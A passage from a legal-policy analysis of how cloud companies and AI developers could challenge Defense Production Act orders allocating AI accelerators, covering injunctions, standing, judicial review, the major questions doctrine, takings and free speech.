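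The Act does not define "willfully". In most criminal cases, the Supreme Court has interpreted the word to require that the defendant knew the conduct was unlawful, as it explained in *Bryan v. United States* (1998). By that standard, a data center manager who misread a set-aside and reserved the wrong machines would not be guilty.

A company that openly refused a written order would have to argue that it honestly thought the order was invalid, and that might not be enough. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), a tax case, the Supreme Court held that an honest misunderstanding of what a law requires can defeat a charge of willfulness, but a belief that the law is unconstitutional cannot. A cloud company's belief that the Act does not cover rented computing time falls somewhere between the two. The company could also argue at trial that the order was in fact invalid, but its executives would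 risk prison if the court disagreed.

Earlier prosecutions are little help. The mask-hoarding case that Dodge and Tucker cite, *United States v. Topouzian* (2021), concerned a separate offense.

The government would more likely ask for an injunction, which is faster to get than a conviction. Under section 706, it has to show only that someone has violated the Act or is about to, and an injunction then "shall be granted without bond". Ordinarily, a party that wins an early injunction posts a bond to cover the other side's losses if the injunction turns out to be wrong, but a cloud company would not have that protection. The government may also sue wherever the company does business, so it could file first in a court it preferred.

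The word "shall" in the Act is less absolute than it looks, because the Act's wording closely follows a World War II price control law. In *Hecht Co. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court held that the earlier law left judges some discretion. The defendant, a department store, had overcharged customers by mistake and was already correcting its errors. A company that had deliberately refused an order would get less sympathy from a judge. But it could still ask the judge to decide first whether the order was lawful, because refusing an invalid order does not violate the Act.

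Once a judge grants the injunction, further refusal is contempt of court, and the $10,000 limit does not apply to fines for contempt. In 1946 the United Mine Workers defied a court order not to strike at coal mines that the government had seized. The trial judge fined the union $3.5 million, which the Supreme Court reduced to $700,000 on condition that the union obeyed the order. The Court also held that a judge can punish someone for violating an injunction even if a higher court later overturns it.

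### If the company complies under protest

A company that obeys an order can sue the official responsible and ask for a temporary restraining order, which usually lasts about two weeks. It would then ask for a preliminary injunction, which can last until the case ends.

The Supreme Court set out the test for a preliminary injunction in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008). The company must show that:

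- it is likely to win the case,
- it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without an injunction,
- the balance of hardships favors it, and
- an injunction is in the public interest.

When the government is the defendant, judges consider the last two factors together. A company that wins its case and wants a permanent injunction faces a similar test, but it must prove its harm and show that money would not repair it.

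Whether a party has shown irreparable harm can by itself decide a request for a court order. In May 2026 California's parks department asked Judge Stephen Wilson to stop Sable from pumping oil through a state park. The department suspected a sinkhole under the pipeline, while Sable's experts thought the hole was a rodent burrow. Wilson found that the department had "manifestly failed" to show irreparable harm, according to the Santa Barbara Independent's *High-Ranking White House Officials to Visit Sable Offshore’s Legally Embattled Pipeline Project* (2026).

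A cloud company's main loss would be revenue, which courts usually consider repairable. Its best argument that the loss is irreparable is that it might never recover the money. The Administrative Procedure Act, the law behind most suits against federal agencies, does not allow damages, and companies have also had trouble recovering losses from DPA work by other means. Hercules, a chemical company, made Agent Orange for the military during the Vietnam War under contracts that the DPA compelled it to perform. It later helped pay a settlement to veterans and sought reimbursement from the government, but the Supreme Court rejected its claim in 1996. The government would answer that a cloud company can seek compensation if the order amounts to taking its property.

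An AI developer that lost its rented cluster would have a stronger claim of irreparable harm. It could lose a training run and fall behind its competitors. Because section 707 protects the cloud company from liability, the developer might also have nobody to sue for the loss.

Anthropic showed irreparable harm in its suit over the Pentagon's decision to call it a supply chain risk. It won a preliminary injunction in March 2026 and most of the case in August. Judge Rita Lin found in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) that the government had violated the company's constitutional rights, a violation that courts treat as irreparable harm. She also relied on evidence that Anthropic could lose half or more of its defense-related revenue. An ordinary set-aside would not punish a company for its speech, so a cloud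 company challenging one would have to rely more on practical harm.

Military need weighs heavily in the rest of the test. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's sonar training because the Navy's need to train outweighed possible harm to whales. The Pentagon would make the same argument about an AI system it needed soon. A judge could also compromise, such as by letting the Pentagon keep machines that would otherwise be idle and returning the rest to customers.

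### Who can sue

A plaintiff in federal court needs standing, which means a real injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The owner of the hardware has standing because the order controls how it uses its property. But the owner may not want to sue if it profits from the order. In the hypothetical 30% set-aside, the cloud company would make an extra $118 million if the Pentagon used every accelerator.

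A displaced customer would have more reason to sue. If a developer lost 20,000 rented accelerators on the day a set-aside began, its injury and the cause would be clear. Its case would be weaker if the cloud company had chosen which customers to displace, because the government could blame the injury on that choice.

Start-ups could sue through a trade association. The U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Dismiss* recounts that wind energy associations and environmental groups sued after the Defense Department stopped reviewing wind projects in May 2026. Judge Karin Immergut rejected the government's challenge to their standing, according to *APA Applauds Federal Court Ruling Ordering Pentagon to Restart Wind Energy Reviews* (2026) by the Advanced Power Alliance, one of the plaintiffs.

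A state needs an injury of its own, since it generally cannot sue the federal government just to protect its residents. California could object to the Sable order because it overrode state law. An order that moved work between accelerators in a lawful, running data center might override only private contracts. The state would have a better case if its public university lost machines it had reserved, or if the order required an operator to ignore state limits on diesel generators.

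### What a judge can review

The APA lets a court set aside agency action that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's authority. The DPA exempts regulations issued under it from only part of that law. Section 709 of the DPA lists sections 551 through 559 of title 5 of the U.S. Code, which mostly cover how agencies make rules and hold hearings. It does not list sections 701 through 706, which contain the APA's provisions on judicial review.

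Until 1992, the exemption removed all "functions exercised" under the Act from nearly the whole APA. Congress deliberately narrowed the wording, so a court should conclude that it can review an allocation.

The exemption in section 709 may still deprive a company of one useful argument. Anthropic won part of its case under section 558, which forbids agencies to impose sanctions or issue orders without legal authority, but the exemption makes section 558 inapplicable. A cloud company could reply that the exemption does not cover an order to one company, because such an order is not a "regulation".

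The President is harder to challenge because he is not an "agency" under the APA. The Supreme Court held this in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992). Massachusetts had lost a House seat after the Commerce Department counted overseas military personnel as residents of their home states. The Court also held that the Commerce Secretary's census report was not final agency action, because the President still had to send the results to Congress.

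*Dalton v. Specter* (1994) limited judicial review further. Senator Arlen Specter and others tried to save the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard by arguing that officials had broken the base-closing law before the President approved its closure. The Court held that a claim that the President exceeded a statute is not automatically a constitutional claim, and that courts cannot review a decision that a statute leaves to the President's discretion. Judge Lin cited *Dalton* when she rejected Anthropic's separate claim that President Trump had no power to tell every agency to stop using its products.

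These cases give the civilian-market finding considerable protection from judicial review. Because the President has to approve the finding, a court could treat it like the census report and refuse to consider whether accelerators were really scarce.

The order itself has much less protection from judicial review. When Commerce directs a company to reserve 30,000 accelerators, the company's legal duties change at once, so the directive is final agency action. Anthropic did not sue Trump, but Judge Lin could still grant relief against the agencies that carried out his instructions.

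The government's best argument against APA review comes from *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The law in that case let the CIA director dismiss an employee whenever he "shall deem" it necessary or advisable in the interests of the United States. The Supreme Court held that this wording left judges no standard for reviewing a dismissal under the APA, although the employee could still bring constitutional claims. Section 101(a) sets almost the same test, "shall deem necessary or appropriate".

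But *Webster* protects only the judgment that an order would help national defense. A judge could still decide whether rented computing time is a service, whether an order controls general distribution, and whether Commerce followed its rule on treating suppliers fairly. The judge would give no special deference to the government's reading of the statute. Patrick Jacobi, a former Justice Department lawyer, told Goldberg the same about the Sable order, citing the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*.

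A President could try to avoid the APA by signing the allocation himself. Companies would then sue the officials who enforced it, as the steel companies did in 1952 when they sued Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer instead of Truman. Without the APA, however, the companies could not win just by showing that the order was poorly reasoned. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court limited such claims against agencies to actions that go entirely beyond their powers and violate a specific prohibition in a statute.

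Courts will still decide whether a law gives the President a power, as the Supreme Court did when it struck down the core of Trump's emergency tariffs, which Rozenshtein notes. A cloud company challenging an order would therefore do better to argue that the Act does not authorize it than that the President misjudged the need for it.

### Deference on national security

Judges rarely second-guess officials' views of what the military needs, but it is less clear what they should do when an official's stated reason looks false. *Judicial Review of Pretextual National Security Rationales* (2026) finds no settled standard for such cases. It notes that the Supreme Court has warned against using national security as a "talisman" to ward off inconvenient claims. Yet in *Trump v. Hawaii*, the 2018 case on Trump's travel ban, the justices disagreed about how far to defer.

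Judge Wilson deferred heavily to the administration in California's case against the Sable order. The Santa Barbara Independent's *Trump White House Trumps State of California in Fight over Sable Offshore* (2026) reports that he rejected the state's argument that the administration had not given enough facts to justify using the DPA. KEYT's *Federal Judge Modifies Prior Court Agreement to Allow Continued Oil Production Locally* quotes him as writing that conflict with state agencies "risks dangerous delay" when a national security directive is at stake.

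Judge Lin was far more skeptical in Anthropic's case, but she had unusual evidence. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. A Pentagon official warned that Anthropic might shut off Claude during a military operation, but the government later dropped that argument. The same official called the company an unacceptable threat, then emailed it the day after the designation became final to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticizing it in public.

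In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by mentioning national security. But he thought she gave too little weight to the Pentagon's uncertainty about a supplier that wanted control over lawful military uses of its technology. That concern is weaker for rented accelerators, because the Pentagon could run its own software on them.

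Judges have also rejected national security arguments in cases that did not involve speech. The Maritime Executive's *Judge Orders US Defense Department to Resume Review of Wind Energy Projects* (2026) reports that five courts let work continue on offshore wind projects that the administration had tried to stop on security grounds.

An order for AI compute would probably get considerable deference if it named a military program and officials had written down their reasons beforehand. Commerce's allocation plan would then be the government's most important evidence. A judge would examine an order much more closely if it followed a public quarrel with the company.

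### How much computing time the government could use first

Courts have taken very different amounts of time to rule on recent emergency requests. Anthropic sued on March 9, 2026, and won a preliminary injunction 17 days later. The wind groups sued on May 31 and won one on August 6, 67 days later.

The Sable case took longer. California sued on March 23, ten days after the Energy Department's order (Law360, *California*, 2026), but did not ask for a preliminary injunction until May 1 (California Attorney General, 2026). The order had been in force for 159 days when Judge Wilson refused to block it on August 19.

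The timeline below applies those speeds to the hypothetical cloud company. It assumes that Congress has renewed the Act and that Commerce orders the company to set aside 30,000 accelerators for 90 days starting Monday, February 1, 2027. The Pentagon uses all of them from the first day, which comes to 720,000 accelerator-hours a day. A displaced developer sues on February 5.

| Date in 2027 | Event | Accelerator-hours already used | Share of the total |
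|---|---|---|---|
| February 9 | Restraining order, if a judge acts within days | 5.8 million | 9% |
| February 22 | Preliminary injunction at the speed of Anthropic's case | 15.1 million | 23% |
| April 13 | Preliminary injunction at the speed of the wind case | 51.1 million | 79% |
| May 1 | The order ends | 64.8 million | 100% |
| Early July | Ruling at the speed of California's Sable case | 64.8 million | 100% |

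Even three weeks could be enough for a large project. If the accelerators were H100s on one network and ran at 40% of their peak speed, they could perform about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations by February 22, roughly what analysts think OpenAI used to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. A court could return the machines, but the developer would still have lost three weeks of computing time.

The government could also appeal and ask a higher court to let it keep the machines in the meantime. It did this successfully in the 1952 steel case. A trial judge ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills three weeks after it began, but an appeals court put that ruling on hold. The companies got their mills back only after the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the seizure on June 2, 55 days after it began. That was exceptionally fast for a final decision, but 61% of a 90-day set-aside would have passed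 by then.

If the set-aside ended before a final ruling, the government would probably ask the judge to dismiss the case as moot. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too soon for a court to resolve and are likely to happen again. A ninety-day set-aside should be short enough, but the developer would have to show a reasonable chance of losing its machines to another order.

### Threats without an order

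A threat to use the DPA is harder to challenge than an order. The APA covers final agency action, and an official who only threatens to act has not taken any, so a court has nothing to set aside. A company can sometimes sue early if enforcement is imminent, but it may have little time. Anthropic, for example, had three days to answer Hegseth's ultimatum.

A cloud company facing such a threat might offer 10,000 accelerators on negotiated terms rather than risk an order for 30,000. A public fight could also frighten its customers. After the government acted against Anthropic, more than 100 corporate customers contacted the company with doubts and fears. One partner switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

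Courts have sometimes protected companies that gave in to informal pressure. During the Vietnam War, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas put military orders first at the government's urging and delivered airliners late to Eastern Air Lines. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that this could excuse the delays even though the government had often made its requests informally. A cloud company that gave in to similar pressure might therefore have some defense against claims from the customers it displaced.

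In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment bars officials from coercing private companies in order to punish or suppress speech. A demand for accelerators usually has nothing to do with speech, so a cloud company could rarely use this rule.

A threat can also hurt the government in a later case. Judge Lin observed that Hegseth's proposal to use the DPA implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, and she treated this as evidence that he did not really consider the company a danger.

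## The legal arguments that could defeat or uphold an order

A company that gets a hearing must still persuade the judge that the order is unlawful. Its chances depend largely on how much the order takes and who benefits, as two hypothetical orders near opposite extremes show.

In the first scenario, Commerce orders ten cloud companies to reserve 3% of their accelerators, 30,000 in all, for 90 days. The order names the military program that needs them, and the Pentagon pays the normal price for the machines it uses. Renting all 30,000 would cost about $353 million.

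In the second, the President makes American companies permanently transfer about 4.5 million H100-equivalents to one AI developer, as in *AI 2027*. That developer would then have half of the world's AI compute and, on the scenario's assumptions, about 70% of what American companies hold. Even at the older chips' median price of $1.60 an hour, renting the transferred compute would cost about $63 billion a year.

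### The tariff ruling and the major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorization from Congress to use a power of vast economic or political significance. The Supreme Court has relied on it to block a national eviction moratorium, a COVID-19 vaccine rule covering 84 million people and President Biden's cancellation of $430 billion in student debt.

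The most important recent case is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump*, the Supreme Court's February 2026 ruling against President Trump's emergency tariffs. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA) lets the President "regulate" imports to deal with a foreign threat after declaring an emergency. Trump had used it to put tariffs of at least 10% on goods from every trading partner. Six justices held that the power to "regulate" imports does not include the power to impose tariffs.

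Of the six justices who ruled against the tariffs, only Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Gorsuch and Barrett relied on the major questions doctrine, as The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026) explains. Justices Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought the tariffs failed under ordinary methods of reading a law. Justices Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito dissented. The doctrine still binds lower courts because a majority adopted it in earlier cases such as *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022).

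The DPA's text would support the government better than IEEPA's did. IEEPA lists nine things the President may do to foreign transactions, none of which mentions tariffs or taxes, whereas section 101(a) of the DPA expressly mentions allocating services and facilities. The Supreme Court also distinguished IEEPA from a 1962 trade law under which it had upheld fees on imported oil. That law let the President act "as he deems necessary", and section 101(a) uses nearly the same words. Roberts thought clear authorization especially important because tariffs are taxes, but an allocation order does not raise revenue.

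But Congress can name a power without making clear how far it goes. In the student debt case, *Biden v. Nebraska* (2023), the law let the Secretary of Education "waive or modify" the rules of loan programs. The Supreme Court held that canceling the debt went far beyond modifying the rules. AI companies would argue that a permanent transfer likewise goes beyond allocating the use of their machines, though they could hardly argue that about the set-aside.

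Kavanaugh's dissent in the tariff case lists four considerations the Court has used to decide whether general wording authorizes a major power. He notes that Gorsuch and Barrett identified the same four in earlier cases.

| Consideration | Set-aside of 30,000 accelerators | Transfer to one developer |
|---|---|---|
| Are officials using an old law for an unforeseen purpose? | Congress expected officials to divide scarce industrial capacity, though not computing | Congress gave no sign of expecting them to combine an industry's capacity in one company |
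| Have past officials claimed the power? | Yes, Commerce's rules provide for set-asides | No known example |
| Does the power suit the officials' expertise? | Yes, Commerce runs the allocation system | Commerce has no special skill in choosing which AI developer should survive |
| Is the wording clear? | Yes, it names services and facilities | "Allocate" would have to include a forced sale |

On the last point, the companies might quote Baker's remark, cited by Rozenshtein, that the allocation clause has the kind of broad language that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching". This could help them because courts are wary of finding large powers in obscure provisions. But allocation was one of the main powers in the 1950 Act, and the Senate report discussed it at length, so the companies would have trouble showing that nobody noticed it.

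In *Is Mobilization a Major Question?*, Ward (2025) looks for a dollar threshold in past cases. Ward, who heads an industrial base division at the Pentagon, suggests that a $50 billion program might count as major but admits that this is a big oversimplification. The set-aside would be under 1% of that amount, and the transfer would exceed it within a year. According to Notice & Comment, a blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, most justices want more than significance before they apply the doctrine. The transfer would probably meet that further requirement because it has no precedent.

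The government would argue that the doctrine does not apply to national security. Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito took a similar position on foreign affairs, reasoning that Congress usually means to give the President wide discretion there. Roberts rejected an exception for emergencies and a foreign affairs exception for tariffs, but left open whether other foreign affairs powers might be different.

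This makes the votes hard to predict. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett would need two more justices to apply the doctrine to a DPA order. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson objected to it in earlier cases, so the extra votes would probably have to come from the tariff dissenters, all of whom have used the doctrine against domestic programs. An order about data centers in Virginia is much more domestic than a tariff. But Kavanaugh, one of those dissenters, has written that the doctrine does not reflect what Congress ordinarily intends in national security laws, and the DPA is one.

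*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* (2026), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, argues that courts should apply the major questions doctrine to such orders. It finds that recent presidents have presented economic programs to the public as industrial policy, then defended them in court as foreign affairs. That criticism would fit the transfer well if the President had announced it as a way to win a commercial race with China.

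The transfer could fail even without the major questions doctrine. In the tariff case, Justice Kagan reasoned that letting the President impose unlimited tariffs under IEEPA would make the limits in other tariff laws pointless. A court could similarly reason that allowing the transfer would make the separate, now-lapsed requisition power pointless. The set-aside raises no such problem, and a court would probably uphold it.

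Ward worries most that lawsuits could delay a military mobilization for years, whoever won. He recommends that the Pentagon tell Congress which actions it would need the DPA for, so that Congress can authorize them clearly. This is good advice for large, lasting orders, though a 90-day set-aside could end before a lawsuit over it was decided.

### Who interprets unclear words

Courts used to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now find the best reading themselves. The Department of Justice accepted that standard in its opinion before the Sable order.

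Commerce therefore cannot defend an order just by showing that its definition of a service is plausible. Ward points out that the same problem affects all of Commerce's rules on rated orders and allocation, since nobody can be sure Commerce has interpreted the DPA correctly until someone sues.

*Loper Bright* still leaves the government two useful arguments. The first is that Congress can give officials discretion, and the Supreme Court mentioned "appropriate", which appears in section 101(a), as a word that often does so. A judge would decide what "allocation" means but would leave officials considerable freedom to choose among lawful allocations. For example, Commerce could probably reserve 3% of the accelerators instead of 2% without proving that 3% was the best figure. The pending House bill would weaken this argument by deleting "appropriate".

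Judges may also give weight to an interpretation that officials adopted soon after a law passed and have kept ever since. This supports set-asides more than the transfer. It could also help a company argue that redistributing cloud computing requires the civilian-market finding, as past executive orders imply.

*Loper Bright*'s effect on national security cases is uncertain. Ward discusses the law professor Kristen Eichensehr's prediction that it will have little effect on foreign relations cases, because judges have practical reasons to listen to the executive branch. Ward doubts that a court would easily treat a multibillion-dollar order to an American company as a foreign relations matter.

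### Whether the President could act without the Act

If a court held that the DPA did not authorize the order, the President might claim constitutional authority for it instead. The leading case on that claim is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), which arose from Truman's seizure of the steel mills during the Korean War.

Truman wanted to prevent a strike that he thought would endanger the troops. He based the seizure on his powers as President and commander in chief. Ward describes it as a use of the DPA, which is a common mistake. The Act contained a requisition power at the time, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions and called the procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that Truman needed authority from Congress or the Constitution and had it from neither.

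Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and wrote a separate opinion that courts now use more than the main one. He divided presidential actions into three categories:

- If Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication, the President's power is at its maximum.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events and past practice.
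- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb".

The set-aside would have the strongest support, because Congress has authorized allocation. The Department of Justice makes this argument for DPA orders generally, and adds that they have the force of federal law whatever the President calls them. But a President gets this support only for orders that the Act covers, and applying Jackson's categories would not make a forced sale an allocation.

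If the Act did not cover the transfer, the government would argue that the transfer falls in Jackson's zone of twilight. Jackson put the steel seizure at the lowest ebb of presidential power partly because Truman had bypassed the procedures Congress had provided, including the one in the DPA. The DPA procedure no longer exists, so a President today could not bypass it, and no section of the DPA expressly forbids requisition.

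The companies have the better reply, because Congress let the requisition power lapse while repeatedly renewing the allocation power. This suggests that Congress wanted presidents to manage the use of private industry without taking it over. In *Youngstown*, the justices gave weight to a similar choice, Congress's 1947 decision not to let presidents seize plants to settle labor disputes.

The government could cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), in which the Supreme Court let President Reagan suspend Americans' legal claims against Iran as part of the deal that freed the embassy hostages. No law specifically authorized this, but Congress had long accepted presidents settling such claims. Presidents have no similar history of moving one company's equipment to a competitor. Jackson also warned that commanding the armed forces does not put a president in command of the country's industries.

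*Youngstown* would matter even to a modest order if the DPA expired, because a new order would no longer have Congress's support. If Congress had merely run out of time to renew the Act, the President could argue that it had not decided against him. If Congress had refused to renew the allocation power because it opposed controls on AI compute, his power would be at its weakest. He would have the best chance of defending an order after a sudden attack, such as one that shut down the power grid, but only until Congress had time to act.

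### Whether Congress gave away too much power

The companies could also argue that the allocation clause itself is unconstitutional. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may let the executive fill in the details of a law but may not hand over the power to make law. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has tested such delegations by asking whether Congress supplied an "intelligible principle" to guide the official who uses the power.

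This test is easy to pass. 1935 is the only year in which the Court struck down laws for lacking such a principle. One of those laws let the President ban certain oil shipments between states but gave no guidance on when he should. The Court has since upheld laws under which officials license broadcasters in the "public interest", set "fair and equitable" wartime prices and recover "excessive profits" from military contractors.

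The Court confirmed this approach in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Congress had told the Federal Communications Commission to collect money from telephone companies to help pay for service to poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals, but had not set a rate or a maximum amount. The challengers argued that this let the FCC decide how much to tax. The Court upheld the law 6–3 because Congress had made clear both the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. *Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft* concludes that constitutional limits on delegation probably remain negligible.

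Under that standard, the allocation clause should survive. Its policy is to promote the national defense, a term the Act defines, and section 101(b) limits control of the civilian market. The companies' best response is that Congress must give more guidance when it grants more power. The phrase "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" may be enough guidance for reserving 30,000 accelerators, but it offers a President little guidance for deciding which company should control most of the country's advanced computing.

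Gorsuch, Thomas and Alito dissented in *Consumers' Research*, and Gorsuch has long wanted a stricter test. In the tariff case, Thomas argued that Congress may delegate most of its powers freely, but not the power to make rules for taking away life, liberty or property. He thought tariffs were outside that limit because importing is a privilege. A company's chips are property, so he might be more skeptical of an allocation order than he was of tariffs. The government would answer that the DPA rests on Congress's war powers, which Thomas thinks Congress can delegate.

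Even a sympathetic court would hesitate to strike down the clause, because doing so could endanger ordinary defense orders that depend on similar wording. It could instead read "allocate" narrowly enough to exclude the transfer, so the delegation argument helps the companies most as a reason for that reading.

### Whether the government must pay

The Fifth Amendment forbids the government from taking private property for public use without just compensation. Two recent cases help a cloud company show that an order takes its property.

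In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), raisin growers had to give part of their crop to a government-run reserve, 47% one year and 30% the next. The Supreme Court held that this was a taking, and that movable goods get the same protection from physical seizure as land. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), California required farms to admit union organizers for up to three hours a day, 120 days a year. The Court held that this was also a taking, although the farmers kept their land and the visits were temporary. By the same reasoning, it might be a taking if the government occupied a company's accelerators for 90 days and then returned them.

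The government has a fair answer when a company already rents its machines to outside customers. The Court distinguished *Cedar Point* from cases about businesses open to the public, and the Pentagon would be using the machines much as other customers do. This answer is weaker for a developer that has never let outsiders use its cluster.

Wartime cases show how courts might calculate the payment. During World War II, the government temporarily took over part of a Chicago warehouse that General Motors was leasing. The Supreme Court held in 1945 that the payment should reflect what a tenant would charge to give up the space for a short time, including the cost of moving out. The Army also ran a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and in *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) the Court allowed compensation for the customers the laundry lost. If the government took over a cloud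 company's whole data center, the company could make a similar claim.

This dispute would usually have little practical effect on the set-aside, because the Pentagon pays the normal price for the machines it uses, and just compensation usually means market value. The company would have more reason to sue over machines that the Pentagon reserved but never rented.

In that situation the government would cite *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958). During World War II officials closed gold mines so that miners and equipment could go to more essential work. The Court held that the government owed the owners nothing because it had not taken possession of the mines. A cloud company could reply that officials had no use for the gold mines, while a set-aside holds accelerators for the government's own use, much like the raisin reserve. The company has the better argument, but the question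 is unsettled. *Central Eureka* would help the government more if officials stopped a training run for safety and left the machines idle.

Customers who lose their computing time would have a harder case for compensation. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), the government took a steel company's entire output for 1918, and a buyer lost a valuable contract for some of it. The Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the buyer's contract. But in *International Paper Co. v. United States* (1931), the government took a power company's electricity and cut off water that a paper mill had a right to draw from the company's canal. The Court held that the mill was entitled to payment because it had its own property right in the water.

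Most cloud customers would probably be like the steel buyer, because they contract for capacity and have no right to particular machines. A developer that leased an identified cluster for its exclusive use could argue that it was more like the paper mill.

Even a strong claim for payment usually would not stop an order. The Constitution permits takings as long as the government pays, and owners can sue for the money afterward in the Court of Federal Claims. The Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) that when such a suit is available, judges generally cannot block a lawful taking for public use. A company that wants its machines back must therefore show that the law does not authorize the order or that the taking is not for public use.

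Whether the transfer is for public use would be a serious legal issue. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court allowed a city to take homes for a private redevelopment project because the city had a public purpose, but it also said that the government may not take property just to benefit a particular private party. National defense is clearly a public purpose, so the government would probably win this point if it had a genuine military plan. Its case would be weaker if records showed that officials mainly wanted to help a favored developer.

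The cost might discourage a President more than the lawsuit would. At $30,000 each, 4.5 million H100-equivalents would be worth $135 billion, though used chips would be worth less. In *Youngstown*, Justice William Douglas argued that only Congress could authorize a seizure because only Congress could provide the money to pay for it. But a permanent federal fund now pays most court judgments against the government without a new vote in Congress, so a President could leave the bill to a later administration.

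### Free speech

An order for hardware usually has little to do with speech. If the Pentagon reserves accelerators to plan supply convoys, it does not ask the cloud company to express anything. A developer that loses access to them might argue that it needs the machines to produce and publish a model. But courts usually allow rules that limit speech only as a side effect, provided the government has an important reason unrelated to the speech and does not restrict much more speech than necessary. The Pentagon's order should easily meet that test.

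The government could lose this advantage by singling out a developer for its models' output. In *Minneapolis Star & Tribune Co. v. Minnesota Commissioner of Revenue* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a tax on paper and ink that fell mostly on a few large newspapers. Developers need accelerators to produce their models' answers, much as newspapers need paper and ink. If officials complained about the politics of a chatbot's answers and then took its developer's computing power, the developer would have a serious First Amendment claim. The transfer would also raise a serious First Amendment claim if officials chose the recipient because they preferred the views in its models' answers.

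Forced retraining raises a much stronger First Amendment claim because the government would dictate how a model behaves. Rozenshtein explains the argument that a developer's training decisions are editorial choices, so an order to remove limits on autonomous weapons or surveillance would make the developer express values it rejects. He considers the question unsettled.

The most relevant case is *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), about Florida and Texas laws that restricted how social media companies moderate posts. The Supreme Court recognized that selecting and arranging other people's posts can be protected expression. But Justice Barrett questioned whether this would hold if a company let an AI system decide what was hateful, because a person might not have made the choice. A developer could answer that its staff deliberately chose the values they trained into the model, even if they did not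 write each response.

The government's best reply is that it wants a working tool, not the company's endorsement. In *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), law schools objected to a law that cut federal funding to universities that denied military recruiters the same access as other employers. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, finding that it regulated the schools' conduct rather than their speech and that students would not mistake the recruiters' views for the schools'. Similarly, few people would think a developer endorsed a version of its model that ran only on classified military networks.

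That reply works better for some tasks than for others. Training a model to identify ships in satellite images is mostly a technical job, but training a general model to stop refusing certain requests, or to defend views its developer rejects, looks much more like compelled speech. An order that changed only the contract would fall in between, because the model would stay the same but the developer would have to drop limits that reflect its views.
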